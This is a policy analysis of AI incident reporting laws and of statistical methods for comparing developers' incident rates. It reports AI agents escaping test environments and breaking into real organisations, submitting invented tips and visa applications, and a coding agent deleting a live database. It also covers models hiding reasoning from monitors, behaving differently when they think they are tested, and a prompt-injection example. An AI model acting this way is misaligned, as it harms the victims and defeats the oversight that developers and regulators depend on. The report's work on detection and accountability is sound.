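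The dates of the events give some support to the view that models have become more dangerous. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in 2026, although the company has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025. If the runs had been spread evenly over the 18 months to July 2026, and the searches had covered them all equally well, the chance that all four break-ins fell in the last seven months would be about 2%. But Anthropic has added tests over time, and if three quarters of the runs took place in 2026, the chance rises to 32%. The shared misconfiguration further weakens the clustering as evidence.

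Repeating the same test on successive models is better evidence, because the results don't depend on how hard anyone searched. In Anthropic's simulations, models did not get steadily worse. Mythos 5 did far more harm in the hacking exercise than earlier models, and later models did much less, though Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did more than Opus 4.6. Attempts to escape mostly became rarer. Anthropic thinks it made a mistake in Mythos 5's training by leaving out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic was testing its own products, and newer models may have learned to behave well in tests, so the improvement is less certain than the jump in harmful actions with Mythos 5.

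The consequences could also get worse even if behaviour stays the same. A model that works alone for 34 hours has more opportunities to do damage than one that stops after ten minutes, even if both are equally prone to break rules.

A fall in disclosures would be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic now has software that blocks many escape attempts. This should prevent real break-ins, but outsiders won't know whether the attempts have stopped unless the company also publishes the blocked ones. Incidents may also become harder to find. Fortune (2026) reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's newest model, Astra, reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than that of earlier models. If investigators learn less from each transcript, the number of known incidents could fall even as actual incidents increase.

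## What AI developers are required or asked to report

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves what to publish from their logs. The European Union and California already require developers to report some incidents to the authorities, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Three US federal agencies have issued voluntary guidance. The laws mainly cover serious harm, which the agents in the published cases seldom caused.

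### Four sets of rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how to report them and sets deadlines. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

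California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both cover developers of *frontier models*, which the two states define mainly by the amount of computation used in training. NIST (the national standards institute), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) wrote the federal guidance, which is dated 16 October 2026.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US federal guidance |
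|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Act in force, Code voluntary | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Triggering event | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental rights, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | One of four "critical safety incidents" | Much the same four events | A "control incident" or "control near-miss" |
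| Near misses | Only as background to a serious incident | Only some cases of deception by a model | As in California | Yes |
| Internal testing | Yes, but the Act exempts some unreleased research models | Yes, except deception in a test designed to provoke it | As in California | Yes, this is its main subject |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None |
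| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Affected parties, NIST and the NSA |
| What is published | Nothing routinely | Anonymous yearly summary, from 2027 | Yearly report by the office | Details, where appropriate |
| Exposure data required | No | No | No | No |

California's four critical safety incidents are:

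- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person is hurt or dies as a result.
- A model contributes to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

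Only the deception rule can cover an event that hurt nobody. In the EU, a developer reporting a serious incident under the Code must also describe related patterns, which can include data on near misses, but near misses alone do not require a report.

### The Hugging Face case under these laws

Californian officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. This is unsurprising given the law's wording, because although the agents stole data and compromised computers, nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was far less than a billion dollars. The law's deception rule might have applied, since the agents escaped an environment meant to contain them, but escaping isn't necessarily deceiving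 the developer. The state would also have had to accept that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI notified EU authorities, but this doesn't establish that the law required it to, because a company can report an incident as a precaution. The attack came mainly from an unreleased research model, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The Code, however, covers a model's whole life cycle.

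GovAI points out that other companies may learn little even from a reported incident, because the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned. Outsiders learned the details of the Hugging Face case because OpenAI voluntarily let METR and Redwood Research examine it.

California's first yearly summary could therefore list no critical safety incidents for 2026, even though AI agents broke into several organisations that year. The summary would be accurate under the state's definition, but badly misleading as a count of AI failures. New York's shorter deadline wouldn't have changed the outcome, because New York's definition is so similar to California's.

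### Control incidents and control near misses

The federal agencies' definition of a *control incident* does not require harm. According to National Law Review's summary of the guidance, it happens when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The operator's limits can be explicit or implied. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", the term President Trump in September ordered the executive branch to use.

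A *control near miss* is an event that didn't become a control incident but posed a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The term covers agents nearly crossing a limit, whether or not that would have hurt anyone, so it differs from a near miss in the ordinary safety sense. The invented murder tip was a near miss in the ordinary sense, because it could have done harm if a spam filter hadn't stopped it. Under the federal definition it was probably a control incident, because the model had already left its task and submitted the tip. Hoefer thinks the 20 visa applications also look like a control incident, although the State Department processed none of them.

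"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Suppose a company tells an agent to fill in forms on a practice website that it has copied from a real one:

| What the agent does | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Finds the real website and submits a form there | Control incident |
| Tries to reach the real website through a gap in the network rules that engineers happen to close that morning | Control near miss |
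| Reads a web page where an attacker has hidden an order to send out passwords, and obeys | Not a control incident |
| Submits a real form because an employee told it to | Not a control incident |

The hidden order in the third row is a *prompt injection*. The guidance is meant to isolate failures that originate in the AI system itself, so it excludes prompt injections and models that someone deliberately trained to misbehave on cue. A control incident originates in the AI system, but it can also be a cybersecurity incident, meaning one that targets a computer system or its data.

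The distinction is useful for finding the cause of a failure, but a company whose passwords leak suffers the same loss whether or not an attacker gave the order. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. Investigators may also be unable to tell whether an attacker was involved until they find the page the agent read, so an event could move in or out of the count weeks later.

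The Anthropic break-ins are harder to classify. The models had instructions to attack a fictional company, but they attacked real ones. These were probably control incidents, because the fictional setting implied a limit on the task, though someone could argue that the operator had ordered an attack and the models only hit the wrong target. The guidance also lists exploiting a weakness introduced by human error among its examples, so the open internet connection would not rule out classifying the break-ins as control incidents.

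### Evidence and notification

Much of the guidance is about keeping enough evidence to reconstruct an event. Developers should preserve model weights, the test environment and time-stamped logs that an agent cannot alter. The logs should include any actions that a safeguard rejected. Humans should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Anthropic used Claude to review Claude's transcripts, and another company's model might not share Claude's blind spots.

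Developers should also notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if that organisation was not the final target. They should do so quickly because victims hold evidence that may be deleted. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days, according to the TechRadar piece. OpenAI told Australia about the breach of its Medicare portal after 84 days, which would leave six days to save the earliest records. Anthropic didn't discover its January break-in until August, months after the victim's logs would have been deleted.

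The agencies ask developers to voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with centres at NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, with the public "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Developers must still meet existing legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the voluntary practices to become the benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A company that ignores the guidance could therefore face consequences even though no regulator can enforce it.

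### The White House's demand

The Trump administration had demanded reports before the guidance came out. In early October it set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials and chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Gold (2026) writes in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications had prompted the demand, though Anthropic had itself reported that episode to the government.

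The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting on 15 October. They assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a reporting system, and he was still working out the details with the companies in November. The task force has until about 12 February 2027, 120 days after that first meeting, to decide how the government should handle AI.

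As far as is known, the demand is not legally binding by itself. Six technology companies had signed a one-page White House accord in September, promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes these commitments as voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In December the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have an independent committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Auditors may well find incidents that a company missed, but hiring them does not oblige the company to report to the government.

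The administration's real leverage comes from existing laws. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, pointed to product-liability and corporate-responsibility law in an interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The government can also put pressure on developers that don't report, because it buys AI systems and investigates the companies that sell them. This pressure may work on the six companies that signed the accord, but it leaves smaller developers without a rule to follow or a way to know which events to report.

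Congress could replace the demand with a law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill proposed in July 2026, would require incident reports and independent audits, and would override state laws on three functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. If a federal law overrode the states' reporting rules, its definition of an incident would matter even more, because broader state definitions could no longer cover the incidents it left out.

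### Should near-miss reports be mandatory?

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, making it easier to trace an agent to its developer, and requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, including near misses. Developers would have to plan fixes, and someone would check that the fixes were made. Most of these proposals respond directly to the summer's events, which fell outside California's rules because they caused too little harm.

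The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, argued the opposite two months before the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends mandatory reports only for precisely defined events above a threshold, and voluntary channels for near misses and precursors. The Forum argues that serious cases will get lost among trivial ones if the triggers are too broad, and that companies will interpret vague terms differently. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume that a company has already found the root cause.

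A regulator could require individual reports when an agent gets out of its test environment or contacts an outside system, and only a total count for milder behaviour. This would address the reasonable worry about volume, since no agency could usefully read a report on every episode of mildly biased reasoning like those Anthropic flagged in Mythos 5's training. The Code's deadlines already address the worry about hasty analysis, because developers can file an initial report and follow it with updates and a final report.

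Voluntary sharing has a less encouraging record. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum describes the first year's results as promising and credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements, but gives no counts or examples of near misses. In May 2026, OpenAI discovered messages between training runs. If it told Anthropic, Anthropic did not search its own logs as a result. The agreement doesn't appear to have spread this warning, though it may have helped with other problems, such as techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.

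Voluntary reporting also varies greatly between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded formal response plans at OpenAI but found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. TechRadar reported that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May 2026.

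GovAI has the stronger case for near misses that involve escapes or outside systems, because these are rare enough to report and missing one could have serious consequences. But if the reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, as California's does, the duty would still miss companies that never search their logs. Investigators can search preserved transcripts later, so GovAI's proposal on preserving data may matter as much as its proposal on near misses.

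### Liability and safe harbours

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Lawyers writing in National Law Review therefore advise companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that they can keep the findings out of court. This advice makes sense for one company, but it discourages companies from sharing lessons with each other, as the guidance recommends they do.

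A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive to stay silent can be. Let L be the cost of the legal claims if the incident becomes known, q the chance that someone else exposes it, and F the fine for hiding it. Reporting costs L, and silence costs q × (L + F) on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if

F > L × (1 − q) ÷ q

If the claims would cost $10 million and the chance of exposure is 10%, the fine has to exceed $90 million for reporting to cost less than hiding the incident. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Companies also care about their reputations and sometimes want to do the right thing, so the formula exaggerates how many would hide an incident, but a small fine alone still gives them little reason to report one.

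A *safe harbour* makes reporting cheaper by protecting a company from some penalties if it reports promptly, much as aviation's system waives fines for pilots who report their own mistakes. Suppose it cut the claims against a company that reported an incident from $10 million to $100,000, while a company that stayed silent still risked the full amount. With a 10% chance of exposure, silence would cost $1 million on average, so reporting would be cheaper even without a fine for failing to report. GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements. They need exceptions, because a company that could erase its liability by reporting would have less incentive to prevent the incident. Protecting the contents of the report, while leaving the company liable for the harm, would preserve more of that incentive.

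The White House moved towards this idea in November. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes task force officials urging federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer. The officials thought existing grounds for regulatory action might be outdated and deter companies from sharing information. This was a marked change from October's threats, but it was only a recommendation to agencies, so companies could still expect lawsuits from victims and action by state prosecutors.

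Confidentiality also makes reporting less risky. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a developer can describe a weakness without showing attackers how to use it. But outsiders can't check whether a report was complete or whether the state acted on it. Wei and Heim suggest that learning and accountability may need separate systems, with a voluntary channel for developers and another through which citizens' reports can lead to audits.

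### Reports from outside the frontier companies

Anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it on their own computers, where its developer has no logs and can't see incidents to report. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang argue that a law based on training computation misses such risks, because the danger also depends on how much autonomy an agent has, which tools it can use and where someone deploys it.

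Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole chain of companies that supply and use AI. They think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strict standards on conflicts of interest. New York's new office, DIGIT, could receive reports from the whole chain, but the act places its duties on large developers.

Other industries rely on reports from many sources. In the United States, farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories all report harm from pesticides, because the manufacturer rarely sees who falls ill. Wei and Heim also cite a study of an emergency department in which staff found the most new incidents, but patients and their families reported some that staff had missed. Knowledge about AI is similarly divided, since a developer can see what its agent wrote and a customer can see what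 the agent did to their files.

Outsiders have already helped reveal incidents. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI knew the cause, and independent researchers found the agents' posts on the German wiki. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but most people who notice an agent misbehaving will see something far milder than the law covers. They also may not know which company's model the agent was using. The more reliable ways to identify agents that GovAI has called for would help outsiders report incidents, as well as helping investigators.

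## How incident rates could be compared between AI developers

None of the AI reporting rules in the EU, California or New York, nor the US federal guidance, calls for data on how much activity developers' incidents came from, so a regulator could not calculate a rate from the reports. People who compare developers therefore use other evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test their models and how they treat whistleblowers. Seven experts assigned the grades using public documents and a voluntary survey, which five companies answered. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The grades mostly reflect what companies do to prevent failures, and a company with excellent policies could still have models that fail often.

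### Deciding what counts as an incident

In the template Mengesha and colleagues use, a question about break-ins by AI agents might be: among agent runs with a working internet connection, in how many per quarter did the agent enter another organisation's computers without permission? They also look at events that meet only some of the conditions. If there are many, the question is probably too narrow.

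The definition of an incident should depend on facts that can be checked in logs. The federal term "control incident" covers "significant" actions that compromise an operator's limits, and two developers could honestly disagree about what is significant. California's rule on hard braking by self-driving cars works better because a computer can apply it. An equivalent rule for AI agents might cover any case in which an agent logs in to an outside address with a password its operator did not give it.

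Some cases will still be doubtful. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures about AI agents from 2022 to 2026. In 113 of them, the agent's role was debatable. Of the events that an agent itself caused, 33% did real harm, but sorting all the doubtful cases one way or the other could put that share anywhere from 27% to 42%. Developers could publish a similar range to show whether doubtful cases affect a comparison.

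Incidents that did real harm also need a separate count. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. In the registry, 87 of the 92 failures that happened without an attacker did real harm, compared with 2 of the 199 weaknesses reported through responsible disclosure. A developer that invites researchers to look for weaknesses would therefore have many entries but few cases of real harm, and a single total would make it look careless.

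A severity scale should rely on facts an investigator can check, since the two experts in MIT's pilot test agreed about severity only slightly better than chance. The lowest level could be an attempt that a safeguard blocked, followed by unauthorised contact with an outside system, then unauthorised access, and finally damage or injury. This scale would understate the severity of an event that nearly did great harm.

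### When hundreds of agents act together

Anthropic's break-ins can be counted as seven runs, four incidents or one configuration mistake. The AI Incident Database appears to file the reports about them under a single entry. The choice of unit matters even more for the attack on Hugging Face, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part.

Kumar and colleagues give each campaign one record, however many malicious files or victims it involves. A later attack that exploits a known weakness gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question of harm. These rules reduced 602 candidates to 487 records. The registry logs every merger so anyone who disagrees can undo it.

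No single unit for counting incidents suits every purpose. Suppose one developer has a single attack by 500 cooperating agents, and another has 20 unconnected attacks by one agent each. The first developer looks 25 times worse if we count agents, but 20 times better if we count attacks. The second developer has a recurring problem, while the first had one failure that spread widely.

Developers could avoid disputes over how to count incidents by publishing the number of affected runs, separate attacks and victims. They would need a common rule for grouping runs into attacks, such as grouping runs whose agents exchanged messages or attacked the same target in the same test. The number of affected runs can be used to calculate a rate per run, but the margin of error should depend on the number of separate attacks, because five hundred agents following one plan provide little more evidence about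 how often such plans arise than one agent does.

### Choosing the exposure

Miles suit cars because a car can crash on almost any mile. AI agents have no equally natural unit, and the choice can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, two developers have the same number of incidents:

| | Developer with short runs | Developer with long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
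| Average length of a run | 6 minutes | 10 hours |
| Agent-hours | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Runs with internet access | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Incidents per million runs | 10 | 100 |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 100 | 10 |
| Incidents per million runs with internet access | 200 | 200 |

An incident rate per run does not account for how long the agents worked. A rate per agent-hour does, but it does not account for how fast they worked. If a new model completes each task with the same number of actions in half the time, and each action is as risky as before, its hourly rate doubles although it is no more likely to cause an incident on a given task. Time that an agent spends waiting for a slow program also lowers the hourly rate without preventing any incidents.

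Dividing break-ins by the number of runs with internet access comes closest to measuring how often agents break in when they have the opportunity. However, this rate doesn't show the benefit of isolating agents. If a developer disconnected half of these runs, it could expect half as many break-ins, but its rate per connected run would stay the same. A developer may also not know which runs had internet access, as was the case at Anthropic.

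The right unit depends on what someone wants to know. A customer deciding whether to give an agent a task needs the risk per task, while a researcher studying how a model behaves when it has the chance to do harm needs the rate per opportunity. Developers could publish all three exposure figures with little extra work.

### Separating tests from ordinary use

Each rate should cover only one kind of activity, such as training, evaluation, use by the developer's own staff or use by the public. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. If Anthropic had divided the incidents from that internal use by all its public traffic, the rate would have looked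 misleadingly low.

A comparison also needs a separate column for whether safeguards were on. Measuring a product's risk requires a rate with them on, since a rate with them off shows only how the model behaves. Anthropic ran the tests that led to its break-ins without the cybersecurity safeguards in its released products. It later found that the safeguards on one released model, Fable 5, would have blocked the three break-ins it studied in depth.

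Even a developer's own records of its safeguards can be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled these filters on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. The setting was in place from May 2025 to April 2026, affected about 50,000 people, and also stopped the logging of suspicious messages. Listing those 133 million exchanges as protected would have lowered the calculated incident rate, because it would have added exchanges but no recorded incidents.

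Once each kind of activity has its own rate, an analyst can combine the rates with the same weights for every developer. Suppose a cautious developer does 20% of its runs in tests, with 10 incidents per million test runs and 0.1 per million public runs. Its rival does only 2% of its runs in tests, and both of its rates are twice as high. Overall, the cautious developer has 2.08 incidents per million runs and its rival has 0.60, so the safer company looks more than three times worse. With weights of 10% for tests and 90% for public use, the rates become

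cautious developer: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09

rival: 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 2.18

Someone other than the developers should choose the weights. The method fails if a developer has too few runs of one kind to calculate a usable rate.

### Planting cases to measure detection

Dividing the number of incidents a search finds by the share it catches gives an estimate of the total. An outsider can measure that share by planting known incidents in the logs without telling the people who run the search. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a search finds 40 of 50 planted incidents, the estimated share is 80%, and the true share is probably between 66% and 90%.

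The planted cases must be as hard to find as real ones. Developers could reuse past incidents, but these are probably easier to find than average because somebody has already found them. There are also very few of them. When Anthropic replayed its three break-ins, the software that blocks dangerous actions in its programming tool, Claude Code, would have stopped two. That result is compatible with a true detection probability from 9% to 99%.

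Evaluators could create more cases by restarting a model partway through a real incident, as Anthropic did, and letting it continue differently. They would also have to invent cases unlike any known incident, because otherwise the test would measure only how well the search finds familiar problems.

### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking them, putting them back and checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate the number of incidents if two teams search the same logs separately. Suppose the developer finds 30 incidents, an outside auditor finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The auditor found 12 of the developer's 30, so its search seems to catch about 40% of incidents. If the auditor's 20 incidents are 40% of the total, there are about 50.

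Chapman's formula makes a small correction, because the simple calculation tends to run too high when the numbers are small:

(30 + 1) × (20 + 1) ÷ (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 49

The two teams found 38 different incidents between them and missed an estimated 11 others. By the usual approximation, the total could plausibly be as high as 61.

The formula assumes that the searches are independent, so an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is doubtful if both teams use similar language models to look for similar signs. Suppose 50 incidents leave obvious traces and another 100 leave none that either team can recognise. The teams could find 30 and 20 incidents, with 12 in common, and the formula would give an estimate of 49 when the true number is 150. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about their registry, where duplicate reports cannot show how many events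 nobody disclosed or found.

The estimate can also be too high if the searches draw on different sources. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected AI transcripts that people had shared online over five months and identified 698 incidents related to scheming, in which an AI model secretly works against its instructions. The AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of them. Such a small overlap would produce a very large estimate, but the overlap is small partly because journalists rarely write about a user's post.

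The two searches should therefore cover the same activity by different methods. One team could read transcripts while the other examines network traffic, which a model's persuasive reasoning cannot affect. If the plausible range still spans more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate.

### An invented comparison

Suppose developers A and B agree on a definition of an incident and count the same kind of activity. Suppose also that an outsider has used planted cases to measure each developer's probability of detecting an incident.

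| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 12 | 4 |
| Runs | 100 million | 50 million |
| Raw rate per million runs | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Detection probability | 80% | 20% |
| Estimated incidents that happened | 15 | 20 |
| Corrected rate per million runs | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 95% interval for the corrected rate | 0.08 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 1.02 |

Developer A looks safer than B once the rates allow for missed incidents, although B has the lower raw rate. Under the Poisson model, a count of 12 is compatible with an expected count of 6.2 to 21.0, and a count of 4 with 1.1 to 10.2. Dividing these limits by the detection probability and the number of runs gives the intervals in the last row.

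The two intervals overlap between 0.11 and 0.26, so both developers could have the same true rate. But intervals can overlap even when the true rates differ, so a direct test is better. If the true rates were equal, A would find eight times as many incidents as B, because it has twice as many runs and catches four times as large a share of its incidents. Each of the 16 incidents would then have a one in nine chance of being B's, and B would have four or more of them about 9% of the time, which is a reason to suspect that the rates differ but not strong evidence.

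The detection probabilities are uncertain too. If B's 20% comes from finding 10 of 50 planted cases, the true figure could be from 10% to 34%. That uncertainty alone would put B's corrected rate between 0.24 and 0.80. A customer could reasonably ask B to search its logs better, but could not yet conclude that its models are worse. With four times as many runs and incidents, and the detection probabilities known exactly, the intervals would no longer overlap.

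### Models that recognise a test

Incident rates from tests can mislead if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. For this reason, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results of its simulated break-ins to real use. Tests could overstate the rate of harm if a model thinks nobody can get hurt, or understate it if the model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that no outside observer would see its answer, the model was more willing to admit that its actions might have done harm.

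Evaluators can partly measure how much a model relies on believing that a situation is fake by editing the evidence in a real transcript and restarting the model from there. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 kept going until the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Evaluators could compare developers on this measure by giving all their models the same edited transcripts.

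### Models that change too quickly

A developer's yearly incident rate averages over models that may behave very differently. If a company had used Mythos 5 for a fifth of its runs in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise and Opus 5 for the rest, about 41% of the runs would have been severely harmful, which is neither model's actual rate. Incident records therefore need to name the exact model version, even if that version is unfinished.

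Separating the figures by version leaves fewer incidents in each group. If A and B had collected their data in three months, they would need a year to gather four times as much, and by then both might have replaced their models. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to have the same problem, because the length of task that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so past losses soon stop predicting future ones. For rare incidents, a reliable ranking may only be possible for models that are no longer in use.

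### Rewards for not looking

Correcting for detection removes most of the advantage that a company gains by not searching its logs. Even a company that finds nothing can't claim a rate of zero, because the rule of three then gives an upper limit of

3 ÷ (detection probability × runs)

For 50 million runs, the upper limit is 0.075 incidents per million if the search catches 80% of incidents and 0.3 if it catches 20%. If a company never searches, no upper limit can be calculated. Ranking developers by their upper limits would therefore give them a reason to search well, but it would also favour large companies, which have more runs.

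Targets for low incident counts create other problems, because a manager whose bonus depends on fewer incidents could cancel risky tests, record several attacks as one, or blame a doubtful case on an outside attacker. A target for quick discovery is also flawed, because a company can improve its average discovery time by never finding its old incidents.

Developers could also train models in ways that reduce the number of detected incidents without stopping the behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an experiment in which penalising models for thinking about cheating in their written reasoning taught them to hide those thoughts and keep cheating. A target for the detection probability, measured with planted cases, is harder to game, provided that outsiders design the cases and keep them secret.

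### What each record needs

Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, because the same outcome can have very different causes. If an agent sends private data to a stranger, its software may have failed to filter a malicious instruction, or the agent may have misunderstood its user. Some of this information is too sensitive for a public report, so they separate what a report should include from what a developer should keep for investigators.

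A comparison of rates needs some further details:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Dates of the event, its discovery and the report | Shows how incomplete the latest months are |
| Exact model version | Links the incident to the right activity |
| Kind of activity, and whether safeguards and logging were on | Keeps tests apart from ordinary use |
| Tools, permissions and internet access | Shows whether the agent had the opportunity |
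| Numbers of runs, agents and victims | Lets others apply a different counting rule |
| Which searches found the incident | Makes capture–recapture possible |
| Cause shared with other incidents | Shows which incidents are not independent |

Developers would also have to record most of these details for ordinary runs, because the exposure figures come from those runs. The Agent Incident Registry marks missing facts as unknown. Doing the same here would let analysts see how much of a comparison depends on incomplete records.

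### Who could hold the data

A developer that calculates its own incident rate can choose the definitions that suit it. The developers' existing agreement to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities doesn't solve this, because it doesn't cover the number of runs.

Trout and colleagues propose a shared database for insurers with a standard set of incident categories. The proposal includes working with model developers to track how much AI each policyholder uses, so insurers could also measure exposure. But they would mostly see customers' losses, not what happens in a developer's internal tests. Trout and colleagues also want NIST to run a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's. It could help companies learn from each other's mistakes, but without names it couldn't show whose models fail more often.

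Outside evaluators who work inside the companies are better placed to collect comparable figures. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers nearly the same access as its own staff. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may tell readers what kind of information it left out and whether it agrees with the removal.

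The terms were stricter in a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, to which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed. Under such terms, a reader could not tell whether a developer had left out the number of runs to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

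Six independent researchers could check a company's incident count by planting test cases, running a second search and checking that the company applies the agreed definitions. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He is right if they try to read everything, because with one known break-in per 120 million transcripts, they could read for their entire careers without finding one.

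Evaluators also need to be independent. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays for the work and that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such ties. Even if Accenture does the work well, readers would have good reason to doubt a low incident rate reported by a firm that profits from the developer's success.

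The closest existing example of one organization holding several AI companies' data is METR's work on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR gathered confidential information from the participating companies, which the podcast host Robert Wiblin names as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. It assesses whole companies instead of single models and plans to repeat the exercise periodically. The report examines whether AI agents could start operating inside a company without permission, but the same arrangement could be used to collect counts of incidents and runs under one set of rules.

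METR has also shown it will publicly criticise a company that cooperates with it. In May 2026 it reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence, which included a small staff survey, did not adequately support the conclusion (METR, 2026). But developers decide whether to let evaluators in, so a company that expected a bad result could refuse.
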